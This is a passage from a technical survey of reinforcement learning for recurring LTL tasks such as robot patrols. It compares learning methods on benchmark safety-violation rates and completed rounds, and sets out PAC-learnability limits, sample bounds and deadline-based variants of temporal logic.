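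The journal paper also lets the robot earn an ordinary reward, as long as it still satisfies the formula. This exposes a weakness of GF site, which requires visits to continue forever but doesn't limit the time between them. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step away from the site. If it stays away for k steps between visits and k keeps growing, it satisfies the formula and its average reward is 1, the highest possible. A policy with finite memory can get close to this average but can't reach it. In the paper's example, staying away for a fixed k steps earns an average of k/(k + 2), or 0.98 for k = 98.

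To find such policies, Kazemi and colleagues let the agent collect the side reward most of the time, but at each step they start a test with a small probability β. During a test, the agent receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition. A smaller β brings the average reward closer to the optimum and makes accepting transitions less frequent. In seven case studies, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned nearly the best possible average reward.

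## How trained agents perform on recurring tasks

The learning methods described so far train a robot for one formula, so if the owner adds a checkpoint, training has to start again. Some researchers instead train a neural network that takes the formula as an input, along with the robot's observations. A single network can then attempt formulas that were not in its training data.

### Why LTL2Action cannot learn a patrol

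LTL2Action, an early method of this kind from 2021, rewrites the formula after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example F(r ∧ FG y). Once the agent has reached r, only FG y remains. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true", meaning that nothing remains.

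For a patrol, this never happens. The formula GF p splits into a part about now and a part about the next step:

$$\text{GF}\,p \;\equiv\; \text{F}\,p \wedge \text{X}\,\text{GF}\,p$$

If p holds at the current step, F p is satisfied and GF p remains. If p fails, F p ∧ GF p remains, which is equivalent to GF p. The formula is the same after every step, so the agent receives no reward whether it patrols perfectly or never moves. In general, a formula can turn into "true" only after a good prefix, and GF p has no good prefix.

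Another method, RAD-embeddings, represents tasks with automata that read finite sequences, so it cannot express an endless patrol either. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) therefore left RAD-embeddings out of their tests on endless tasks in *One Subgoal at a Time*.

### How an automaton supplies the next subgoal

Later methods translate the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and look for ways to keep passing through its accepting states. For GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c, DeepLTL searches the automaton for a cycle through "round done" and turns it into a repeating list of subgoals, such as reaching a while avoiding c and then reaching b while avoiding c. Because the list repeats, the robot always has a next subgoal. The network takes the list as input and chooses the robot's actions. If there are several possible lists, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value, and it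 chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

DeepLTL is trained without formulas, on random lists of subgoals that gradually get longer. Some lists end with an instruction to stay in one place. The training objective is the discounted number of visits to accepting states, and Abate and colleagues point out that maximising the satisfaction probability would require a more sophisticated objective. Guo and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.94 in the grid experiments of SpecRLBench, so a reward 75 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. The network therefore learns rather short-sighted behaviour, and the patrol continues because the automaton keeps issuing subgoals, much as a scheduler can restart a finite patrol round.

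GenZ-LTL (Guo et al., 2025) shows the network only the current subgoal. If a robot has a separate distance reading for each colour, GenZ-LTL reduces these to two, one for the colour to reach and one that combines all the colours to avoid. Training treats avoidance as a hard constraint, rewarding progress only if the robot stays out of forbidden zones wherever a safe route exists. If a subgoal takes too long, the agent switches to another that the automaton allows.

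GCRL-LTL, an older method, also pursues one subgoal at a time, but it uses a rule of thumb to avoid forbidden zones. When the robot seems about to enter one, the program blocks the action that leads there most directly.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* introduces StructLTL. Like DeepLTL, it gives the network a list, but it writes each entry as a short logical formula. If the automaton moves on when the set of true labels is {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} or {a, b, d}, StructLTL writes a ∧ ¬c instead of listing the four sets. The network can also take later subgoals into account when it pursues the current one. This helps when, for example, two rooms contain a, but one of them locks behind the robot and cuts it off from b, the next subgoal.

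SemLTL returns to rewriting formulas and fixes the fault in LTL2Action. Abate and colleagues attach two formulas to each state of the automaton. For GF r, the main formula stays GF r throughout, and the second starts as F r. When the robot reaches r, the second formula becomes "true", the automaton records an accepting visit, and the second formula resets to F r, so the agent gets a signal at every visit. SemLTL also builds the automaton's states only as the robot needs them, whereas DeepLTL must build the whole automaton and list its accepting paths in advance.

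### The test environments and tasks

Most of the tests use simulated worlds in which the places change position from one run to the next:

- LetterWorld is a grid of 7 × 7 cells with twelve letters, each in two cells. An agent that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other.
- ZoneEnv is a flat area with coloured circular zones. The basic robot steers and accelerates, and senses how far away each colour is.
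- In the arm environments, a robot arm with seven joints moves its gripper into coloured regions of space.
- In Warehouse, a robot carries vases and crates between marked regions.

In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues use three kinds of infinite-horizon task. Recurrence tasks require the agent to keep returning to certain places. In ZoneEnv, for example, GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) requires the robot to visit the blue and green zones infinitely often and never enter yellow or magenta. The LetterWorld version is harder, with five letters to keep visiting and six to avoid. Response tasks require a visit to one zone after each visit to another. Persistence tasks require the robot to reach a zone and stay there. For example, FG yellow ∧ G ¬(green ∨ blue ∨ magenta) requires it to eventually remain in yellow without ever entering the other three zones.

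*JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplements six methods in a single code base, which removes many incidental differences between them. Its suite has ten recurrence tasks for each of the four environments. In one Warehouse task, the robot must keep picking up crates, visiting region B without a crate, and passing through the door area.

All the methods in the suite assume that labels are always correct. A real robot that mistakes one checkpoint for another would update its automaton incorrectly and could pursue the wrong subgoal.

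### Safety violations on finite and endless tasks

Guo and colleagues measured how often agents entered a forbidden place. The table compares the results on finite tasks more complex than those in training with the results on endless recurrence tasks.

| Share of runs with a violation | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, finite | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 56% | 37% | 3% |
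| ZoneEnv, finite | 11% | 13% | 1% |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Arm, finite | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Arm, recurrence | 25% | 6% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is harder to maintain over long periods and that modeling it explicitly, as GenZ-LTL does, helps. The second conclusion has good support, since GenZ-LTL had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, in every comparison. The number of forbidden places also seems to matter. In Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper, DeepLTL violated the task in 9% of runs on a LetterWorld patrol with three letters to visit and only three to avoid.

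The first conclusion needs more care, because agents had much more time to make mistakes in runs on infinite-horizon tasks. A run on a finite-horizon task ends when the agent succeeds, which took DeepLTL about 565 steps in ZoneEnv. In the 2025 paper, infinite-horizon runs were ten times as long as training episodes, or 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv. SpecRLBench lists a maximum of 1,000 steps for ZoneEnv, but some of its agents averaged about 8,000 accepting visits per run, so its infinite-horizon runs were probably also 10,000 steps long.

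DeepLTL committed a violation in 34% of its 10,000-step runs, compared with about 91% expected if it had a constant 13% risk for every 565 steps. The estimate is rough because the two kinds of task forbid different things at different times, but it suggests that the higher violation rates come from longer exposure and not from the agent becoming more likely to commit a violation as the run goes on.

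Even a low violation rate is a serious problem for an endless task. If 4% of runs violate G ¬obstacle within 10,000 steps and the risk stays constant, about 34% will have done so by 100,000 steps and 98% by a million. The probability of satisfying the specification over an infinite run is then 0, although 96% of the 10,000-step runs had no violations. A rate of 0% in the table does not rule this out. Guo and colleagues ran 500 trials for each task, and if all 500 independent trials are free of violations, the true rate per trial could still be as high as about 0.6%.

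The problem is worse with several robots. Guo and colleagues placed individually trained agents in a shared ZoneEnv, where a central program tracked the formula. One task required two robots to repeatedly be in specified zones at the same step. On tasks of this kind, DeepLTL completed about 5 rounds per run and violated the task in 48% of runs, compared with 14 rounds and 7% for GenZ-LTL.

### Keeping moving and staying put

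Jackermeier and colleagues counted how many times each agent completed an accepting cycle of the automaton. Runs lasted 75 steps in LetterWorld and 1,000 steps in the arm and Warehouse environments. Counts are much larger for tasks that require the agent to settle somewhere, because every accepting step is counted.

| Average count per run | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Arm | Warehouse | Staying, ZoneEnv | Staying, Warehouse |
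|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 8.2 | 6.5 | 35.0 | – | 492 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 322 | 103 |
| GCRL-LTL | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 | – | 30 | – |
| StructLTL | 5.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 | 573 | 810 |
| DeepLTL | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 540 | 618 |
| SemLTL | 4.2 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 533 | 674 |

GenZ-LTL completes the most rounds wherever it can use simplified observations. Without them, the number of rounds it completes with the arm falls from 35.0 to 5.1, so much of its lead there comes from the simplifying function, which was handwritten for that environment. The function does not work in Warehouse, where StructLTL leads.

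Performance on finite tasks is a poor guide to performance on endless ones. In Warehouse, SemLTL succeeded on 83% of the finite tasks, slightly more than DeepLTL, but completed only 0.2 rounds per run on the recurrence tasks, so most of its runs must have ended without a complete round. Yet it was second best in Warehouse at settling in one place. GCRL-LTL, by contrast, patrols ZoneEnv well but rarely stays anywhere for long, probably because it was trained only to reach places.

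GCRL-LTL also does much better here than in SpecRLBench, where it completed about 2 rounds of the LetterWorld recurrence tasks, compared with DeepLTL's 13. One likely reason is that GCRL-LTL is weak at avoiding forbidden places, which all the SpecRLBench tasks require but only two of the ten recurrence tasks in Jaxolotl's LetterWorld suite do.

### Subgoals that spoil later ones

These environments are forgiving, because a robot that has reached one zone can normally still reach all the others. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested a version of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone removes every green zone for the rest of the run. The tasks were finite, but they pose the same difficulty as a patrol whose early rounds can wear out the robot. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 70% of runs and GCRL-LTL in 67%, compared with 93% for StructLTL and 84% for DeepLTL.

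A simpler test isolates the cause. At its first step, the agent enters one of two one-way conveyor belts. The early subgoals lie along both belts, but only one belt leads to the last subgoal. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, no better than an agent that always takes the same belt, because they choose a belt based only on the first subgoal. The methods that read the whole task generally chose correctly, even with 32 subgoals. Likewise, in the two-route patrol, an agent that considers only the next visit would have no reason to avoid the fast route. GenZ-LTL's high counts in forgiving environments are not evidence that it would avoid that route.

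### What a count of rounds can show

All these counts come from runs of limited length, and after any such run the agent could keep patrolling or stop permanently. Without further assumptions, a count of 50 rounds therefore proves only that the agent completed 50 rounds.

In LetterWorld, a short test could prove that a patrol is endless. Nothing is random once the letters are in place. Suppose that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation and carries no memory between rounds except the automaton's state. Suppose also that the automaton ends every round at the same letter, as the earlier one for GF a ∧ GF b does at b. That letter occupies two cells, so at least two of any three completed rounds end in the same cell. From then on, the agent must repeat what it did between those two moments, so if it has broken no rule by the second, it never will. Three rounds are enough,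 and many of the tested agents completed more. The testers would still have to check each run for a repetition, because an average count doesn't reveal one.

The argument doesn't apply to ZoneEnv or the arm, where positions and speeds vary continuously and practically never repeat exactly. There, the counts are statistical evidence. Many completed rounds across many layouts make it unlikely that the agent often gets stuck under the test conditions. The counts provide little evidence about rare failures, or about wear and other slow changes that the simulator leaves out.

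An average can also obscure the fact that some agents stopped completing rounds. An average of 50 rounds per run could mean that every run completed 50, or that half completed 100 and the rest stalled at the start. Researchers could detect stalling by reporting how long before the end of each run the last round finished, or by comparing the number of rounds completed in the first and second halves of the run.

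The 2025 paper on GenZ-LTL scores persistence tasks by the number of consecutive steps, ending with the last one, that the robot spends in the zone. A robot that stays for 9,999 steps and leaves on the last one scores 0, while a robot that arrives on the last step scores 1. Whether the score is positive therefore depends only on the last step, as does the truth of FG p under LTLf.

### Whether more rounds are better

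An agent that completes more rounds is not necessarily more likely to satisfy the formula. In Jaxolotl's ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL completed about twice as many rounds as DeepLTL. If both continue forever without a violation, both satisfy GF a ∧ GF b and they differ only in speed. The count also depends on how many places make up a round. GenZ-LTL's arm completed 67.7 rounds on a task with two recurring zones and 32.1 on one with three, but these counts don't measure how reliably it did either task.

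The agent that completes more rounds is sometimes also the less safe one. On the arm's recurrence tasks in SpecRLBench, GCRL-LTL averaged 9.6 rounds and DeepLTL 8.4, but GCRL-LTL violated the task in 25% of runs and DeepLTL in 6%. The averages exclude runs with a violation, so GCRL-LTL's covers only 75% of its runs. A low violation rate can also mislead by itself, because an arm can avoid all the wrong places without ever settling in the right one. On the arm's persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL had a violation rate of 0% but averaged a single accepting visit per run.

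Jackermeier and colleagues report only the number of accepting visits for endless tasks, which makes safety hard to judge. Two of their ZoneEnv tasks require visits to the same three colours, but one also forbids purple. The ban lowered DeepLTL's count from 3.3 to 2.3 and GCRL-LTL's from 6.0 to 4.5, while GenZ-LTL's barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.6. The counts alone don't show whether the robots took longer routes around the purple zones, which can still satisfy the formula, or entered them, which violates it and prevents further accepting visits.

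## How much experience a learner needs

Le and colleagues proved that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL formula in the limit, but they gave no bound on how long this takes. An engineer has to stop training at some point, and would like a promise about the policy at that moment. Learning theory has a standard form for such promises, the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The engineer chooses two small numbers:

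- ε limits the shortfall. The policy's satisfaction probability may be at most ε below the best achievable one.
- δ limits the risk of bad luck in training. The learner has to produce such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, training has at least a 90% chance of producing a policy within five percentage points of the best. The learner also has to know in advance how many samples, or observed transitions, are enough. This number can grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. It cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

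Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a guarantee of this kind that holds in every environment exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps always decide it. GF site, F goal and G ¬obstacle are not finitary, so none of them has such a guarantee. Alur and colleagues independently proved that at least one safety formula has no such guarantee, while Yang and colleagues' theorem rules one out for every non-finitary formula. Their theorem applies even to a learner with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state it chooses, which a physical robot cannot do.

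### Two environments that look the same

The proof starts with the formula F site and two environments that a learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two buttons. One opens a door to the site, and the other opens a trapdoor to a cellar. Once the robot enters the site or the cellar, it can never leave. Each button press works only with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the first environment the left button opens the door, and in the second the right button does.

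1. Until a press works, the robot's experience is the same in both environments, so the learner has no basis for preferring either button.
2. Any policy that presses a button at every step eventually leaves the lobby with probability 1. The button that finally works leads to the site in exactly one of the two environments, so the policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. The best achievable probability is 1 in each. For ε below one half, no policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both, and a learner that has seen no press work fails at least half the time in one of them.
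3. The probability that N presses all do nothing is $(1-p)^N$.
4. In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. For this to be at most δ, it needs

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

| p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 160 |
| 0.0001 | about 16,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

Every row has the same three states, two actions, ε and δ, so no number of presses calculated from these alone is enough for every p. If p is one in a million and a learner stops after a million presses, it has a 37% chance of having seen nothing happen. Its probability of failure is therefore at least 18% in one of the environments. As p shrinks, this figure approaches 50%, the same as choosing by coin toss.

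### From one door to an endless patrol

The argument from the same two environments also applies to GF site. A robot that reaches the site in either environment stays there, so a run satisfies GF site exactly when it satisfies F site.

For other formulas, Yang and colleagues build similar environments from uncommittable runs, which end in a loop that the robot could leave at any time with the opposite result. In the base-and-job mission, for example, the lobby becomes a loop in which the robot visits the base and does a job. At the end of each round, the robot chooses between two actions. Either action starts another round with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action leads to a second copy of the loop, where the robot works forever, and the other leads to a corridor with no exit. The robot does its job perfectly until then, and its record does not indicate which action is safe.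 The sample bound is the same as before.

This construction works for every non-finitary formula because each has an uncommittable run. The finitary formulas are those that are both safety and guarantee formulas, so any other formula fails to be one or the other. Suppose a formula is not a guarantee formula. If no accepting loop in its Rabin automaton had a path to a rejecting loop, a run that reached an accepting loop could no longer violate the formula. Every satisfying run would then have a good prefix, which would make the formula a guarantee formula. So some accepting loop has a path to a rejecting loop, and repeating that accepting loop gives a satisfying uncommittable run. A similar argument gives a violating uncommittable run for any formula that is not a safety formula. GF site is neither a guarantee nor a safety formula, so it has both satisfying and violating uncommittable runs.

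For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues use an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards. Apart from logarithmic factors, its sample bound is

$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon},$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The states here include the progress recorded by an automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

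### Fifteen algorithms on rare transitions

Yang and colleagues also tested how well existing methods perform as p gets smaller. They made 15 methods by combining five reward schemes, including the two-discount scheme and the reachability construction with ζ, with three learning algorithms. They trained each method in the environment with the two buttons, using five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 amounts of experience between 10 and 100,000 samples. They repeated the training in each setting to estimate how often it produced a policy within 0.1 of the best.

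For each value of p, the success rate of the two-discount scheme with Q-learning rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The smaller p was, the more samples the scheme needed to reach 90%. The other methods gave similar results, as did a second test in which a robot had to reach a goal on a grid with traps and cells where it often failed to move. An engineer who doesn't know p cannot tell which curve a training run is following, or therefore when to stop.

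Yang and colleagues describe the growth in samples as exponential, but a number of samples proportional to 1/p would also grow by a constant factor at each step, because each value of p in the first test was about a third of the previous one. For small p, the theoretical minimum is close to log(1/(2δ))/p, which is proportional to 1/p. Both tests used formulas of the form F goal, not patrol formulas, though in the first environment the same runs satisfy both kinds.

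### Telling the learner how long to watch

The proof requires p to be arbitrarily small, so it doesn't apply if the learner knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Suppose an engineer guarantees that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If a route carries a risk of breakdown at each step, that risk is then at least 1%, and a robot would complete 459 steps without a breakdown less than 1% of the time. Completing that many steps without a breakdown is therefore good evidence that the route is safe. Without the guarantee, the risk could still be too small to have shown up, however many steps the robot has completed.

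In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues used a known smallest transition probability in this way. That year, Fu and Topcu gave a method that needs to know which transitions are possible and how long the system takes to settle. Perez and colleagues' learner is given the numbers of states and actions and the ε-recurrence time T, but not the list of possible transitions. T is the number of steps after which a run has very probably visited every state twice in some group of states it cannot leave. T must be long enough for this to hold under every policy that makes a fixed choice in each state, including bad ones.

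Checking a single policy shows how T helps. The engineer runs the policy many times for T steps and draws a graph of the transitions in each run. With probability at least 1 − ε, the group of states in which the run ends up in this graph is one that it would never leave, so the engineer can see whether the group contains the site. The share of runs that pass this test is within 2ε of the satisfaction probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

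$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is 600 runs.

To find a good policy, the learner of Perez and colleagues builds a model of the environment:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a pair of state and action as known after k tries.
2. For known pairs, the model uses the observed frequencies. For unknown pairs, it assumes that the action leads straight to success.
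3. The learner computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps from the start and updates the counts.
4. It repeats this until all the pairs it could encounter within T steps are known.

The optimistic assumption in the second step makes the learner explore. If an untried action could matter, the model makes it look attractive, and the learner tries it until it knows better. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner spends at most about

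$$\frac{|S|^3|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

steps on policies that are more than 9ε below the best, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

Perez and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a trap, where a robot that often slips has to keep visiting two cells. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k gives about 71 million samples per state-action pair, or 3.4 billion for all 48 pairs. Training took about 40 minutes on an ordinary computer. The formal guarantee was only a policy within 0.3 of the best with probability 0.9, but every policy they observed was optimal. They conclude that k may be much larger than necessary. A second test, on a chain of states, also gave good policies with a small k.

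Finding T is the harder problem. If a route has a breakdown risk of 0.001 per step and ε is 0.05, T is about 3,000. Dividing the risk by ten multiplies T by ten and the sample bound by a thousand. An engineer who guesses too small a T loses the guarantee without warning.

### Rare exits and rare returns

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in the revised version of *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, give a smaller bound for recurrence tasks such as GF site. Their learner has a simulator that can try any action in any state. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs for each pair of state and action is

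$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

B is an upper limit on the average time the robot takes to reach states that it will keep revisiting, whatever fixed choices it makes. The p in this formula has a narrower meaning than before. It is a lower limit on the probabilities of transitions inside a maximal end component, the largest possible set of states and actions within which the robot can stay and move around forever.

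The learner first records which transitions occur in its samples and uses this record to find the maximal end components. It then merges each component into a single state with an extra action, "stay", that counts as success if the component contains the site. Finally, it uses the observed frequencies to solve the remaining problem of reaching a good component.

An incomplete record can mislead the learner in two ways. If an internal transition is missing, a place where the robot could patrol may seem to be a dead end. The chance of this depends on p. If an exit is missing, a set of states that the robot can leave may seem closed. The chance of this depends on B. A robot that keeps to a set with only rare exits takes a long time to settle, so rare exits imply a large B. For example, with lobby buttons that work one time in a thousand, the robot takes 1,000 steps on average to leave, so B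 is 1,000. The lobby doors are not internal transitions, because the robot never returns to the lobby.

The two terms grow differently because one observation proves that a transition exists, while estimating a probability to within ε takes many. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.05, the terms are 1,000 and 40,000. Halving ε leaves the first unchanged and quadruples the second. If p is one in a million, the first term is a million, much larger than the second.

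Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The argument for the 1/p term uses an environment like this one. A robot can go through a gate that leads, with equal probability, to a site where it stays forever or to a locked yard. It can also walk to a second site, from which it always slides down to a dock. At the dock it can try to climb back up, and each attempt succeeds with probability β.

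If β is 0, the robot can visit the second site only once, and the gamble is the best choice, with a satisfaction probability of one half. If β is positive, however small, a robot that keeps climbing returns to the second site infinitely often with probability 1. A learner that must find a policy within a quarter of the best therefore has to find out whether β is 0. If it knows only that a positive β would be at least p, this takes on the order of 1/p attempts at the dock. B does not help, because the robot reaches the states it will keep revisiting within two steps whatever β is.

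### Why average reward escapes the 1/p term

Suppose the robot at the gate instead earns 1 for every step at a site and wants the highest limit-average reward. If it keeps climbing back from the dock, it spends a share of

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

of its time at the second site. With β = 0.001, that is one step in 1,001. The gamble has an expected average of one half, so it is at least as good for every β, and a learner that never finds out about the climb loses nothing. A rare return adds almost nothing to the average, but it raises the probability of infinitely many visits from 0 to 1.

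Rare transitions can still affect averages. If the robot stayed at the second site for 1,000 steps after each climb, it would spend half its time there. Sample bounds for average reward account for such cases by using the bias span, H, as well as B. The bias of a starting state is the total reward that a run from there earns above or below its long-run average rate, and H is the largest difference in bias between two states under any fixed policy. With long stays at the second site, H is at least 500. In the original version, H is below 2 for every β, however rare the climb is.

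Learning to maximize average reward also requires some knowledge of the environment. Perez and colleagues give an example much like the earlier one with home and away. One action is safe and the other has a small chance of sending the robot away for good, so the learner has to see the robot leave at least once to be sure of choosing correctly. This rare exit makes B large. The saving in experience when returns are rare also doesn't help an owner who wants GF site, because the gamble violates that specification half the time.

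If the engineer has no values for p and B, the learner of Wagner and colleagues can run repeatedly with more samples, a larger assumed B and a smaller ε each time. The satisfaction probability of its policies then approaches the best possible value, but there is again no guarantee after any particular number of samples.

### Guarantees that may turn out empty

A learner can also report how much it has established. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger for tasks such as F goal. It runs for a set time, then returns a policy and ε, the largest shortfall still possible. The engineer doesn't choose ε in advance, and it can be as large as 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy. In the lobby, an accurate report would be uninformative until a button had worked. Such a report may still be useful, because the engineer knows that training has not yet produced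 a guarantee and can continue it.

### Objectives that fade with time

The remaining option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a condition under which this works. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A learner can then ignore everything after step H and use a finite-horizon algorithm, with only a small error. GF site does not meet this condition, because no finite prefix of a run determines whether it holds.

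Discounted rewards meet the condition because they give distant steps little weight. If the rewards are scaled so that the total never exceeds 1, H = 299 is enough for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05. Suppose the robot in the lobby earns 0.01 for every step at the site and p is one in a million. The discounted total is then about 0.0001 for the best policy and 0 for the worst. A learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy without pressing either button, because the objective gives almost the same value to policies that lead to the site and policies that lead to the cellar.

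Yang and colleagues prove that any computable objective is uniformly continuous and therefore learnable. An objective is computable if a program can approximate the score of a run as closely as desired in finitely many steps, and so after reading only a prefix of the run. An objective can also be learnable without being computable. For example, suppose an objective gives 0 to the sequence abaabaaab..., in which the stretches of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, but a policy with finite memory in a finite environment produces that exact sequence with probability 0. Every such policy is therefore optimal, so a learner can choose one without any experience. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in practical use that is learnable for a reason like this.

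The two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues is also continuous for fixed discount factors, so it has a PAC guarantee. With γ = 0.99999 and ε = 0.05, the horizon H is about 300,000 steps. But the guarantee applies to the scheme's own score, and maximizing that score gives the right policy for the formula only if γ is above the unknown threshold.

### A temporal logic with expiring operators

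Geometric LTL (GLTL), which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each "always", "eventually" and "until" operator a fixed probability θ of expiring at every step. With θ = 0.01, an operator lasts about 100 steps on average. The formula $F_\theta$ goal is true if the robot reaches the goal before the operator expires, and $G_\theta$ safe is true if the robot stays safe until the operator expires. The score of a run is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula is true.

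Yang and colleagues prove that GLTL objectives are uniformly continuous. If all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, nothing that happens afterwards affects its truth. For operators with expiry probabilities $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$, the chance that this has not happened within H steps is

$$(1 - \theta_1\theta_2\cdots)^H.$$

For the patrol formula $G_\theta F_\theta$ site with θ = 0.01, this falls below 0.05 after about 30,000 steps, so a learner can stop there.

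The patrol formula now has a different meaning. It requires that, until "always" expires, the robot reaches the site again before "eventually" does. Frequent visits therefore raise the score, and a breakdown matters less the later it comes. In the two-route patrol, the scores are:

| θ for both operators | Motor lasts | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |
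| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 200 steps | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A smaller θ makes the slow route better, and a longer-lasting motor reverses the result again, as it did with the discount factor. An engineer who chooses GLTL can tell in advance how much training is enough, but the best policy may stop patrolling.

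## Deadlines, visit rates and competing goals

A robot that visits the site at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF site, although it makes only 20 visits in the first million steps and each wait is about twice as long as the one before. Few owners would accept such a patrol. A Büchi automaton translated from the formula also accepts this run. Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010) point out in *Promptness in ω-regular automata* that acceptance depends on which states recur, with no bound on the number of transitions between visits.

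### A visit within k steps

LTL can state a deadline directly. Let F≤k site mean "site now or within the next k steps", which is short for site ∨ X site ∨ XX site and so on, up to k X's. The patrol with a deadline is then

$$\text{G}\,\text{F}_{\leq k}\,\text{site}.$$

A run violates this formula as soon as k + 1 steps in a row pass without a visit. Every violation can therefore be detected from a finite prefix, which makes the formula a safety property. No finite prefix can prove success, because the robot can always park after its latest visit. A monitor for the formula needs only a counter that restarts at each visit, and it raises an alarm if the robot parks, whereas a monitor for GF site never reaches a verdict.

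The engineer has to choose k. For the two-route patrol, together with the earlier third route that reaches the site every tenth step, the results are:

| k | Fast route | Slow route | Every tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fails at step 103 | fails at step 2 | fails at step 2 |
| 4 | fails at step 105 | satisfies | fails at step 4 |
| 10 | fails at step 111 | satisfies | satisfies |

No route satisfies the formula when k = 2, while k = 10 is loose enough to accept both the slow route and one that takes more than twice as long between visits. A long deadline also makes planning harder, because the automaton needs k + 2 states to count steps. At one step per second, a one-week deadline requires about 600,000 automaton states for every state of the map.

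Randomness causes a more serious problem, because a robot whose every attempt can fail independently will eventually miss any fixed deadline. Suppose the robot tries to enter the site at every step and succeeds with probability 0.9 each time. It satisfies GF site with probability 1, but with k = 5 it misses the deadline when six attempts in a row fail. This takes about 1.1 million steps on average but is certain to happen eventually. The probability of satisfying the deadline formula is therefore 0, and raising k only postpones the first miss.

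A required rate of visits is easier to meet. The same robot spends 90% of its steps at the site in the long run, so it meets any required rate up to 90%. Meeting a deadline of k guarantees a rate of at least one visit in k + 1 steps, but meeting a required rate does not guarantee that any deadline is met. Suppose a robot's nth absence lasts n steps and it then spends n² steps at the site. Its share of time at the site approaches 100%, but its absences grow without limit.

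### Leaving the deadline open

Engineers often want a deadline but can't say which. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, observe that designers tend to read F as F≤k with an unknown k. They extend LTL with a "prompt eventually" operator, F_p. A system satisfies a formula with F_p if there is a single k for which it satisfies the same formula with F≤k in place of F_p.

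The run with doubling gaps fails G F_p site because its gaps eventually exceed any k. Kupferman and colleagues also require a single k for the whole system, which rules out other cases. Suppose a robot waits in a lobby until someone opens the door to the site, and someone always eventually does. Each run reaches the site within some number of steps, but no single bound holds for all runs, so the system satisfies F site but fails F_p site.

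The version of the logic in *Prompt Delay* (2016) does not allow F_p on the left of an implication. A larger k therefore never makes a true formula false, so an engineer can look for the smallest k that works. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) studies this search for controllers that must handle whatever their environment does. It finds an approximate answer in time that is doubly exponential in the worst case.

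Leaving k open also limits monitoring, because no prefix can refute G F_p site when a longer deadline might still hold. Nor can a finite automaton check whether the gaps in a single run are bounded. Two omega-regular properties that agree on every run ending in a repeated loop agree on all runs. On runs with such a loop, GF site holds exactly when the gaps between visits are bounded, since the loop has a fixed length. But the run with doubling gaps satisfies GF site and has unbounded gaps, so "the gaps are bounded" cannot be omega-regular. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a robot with finite memory and no random choices always ends up in a loop, so if it keeps returning to the site for ever, it meets some deadline.

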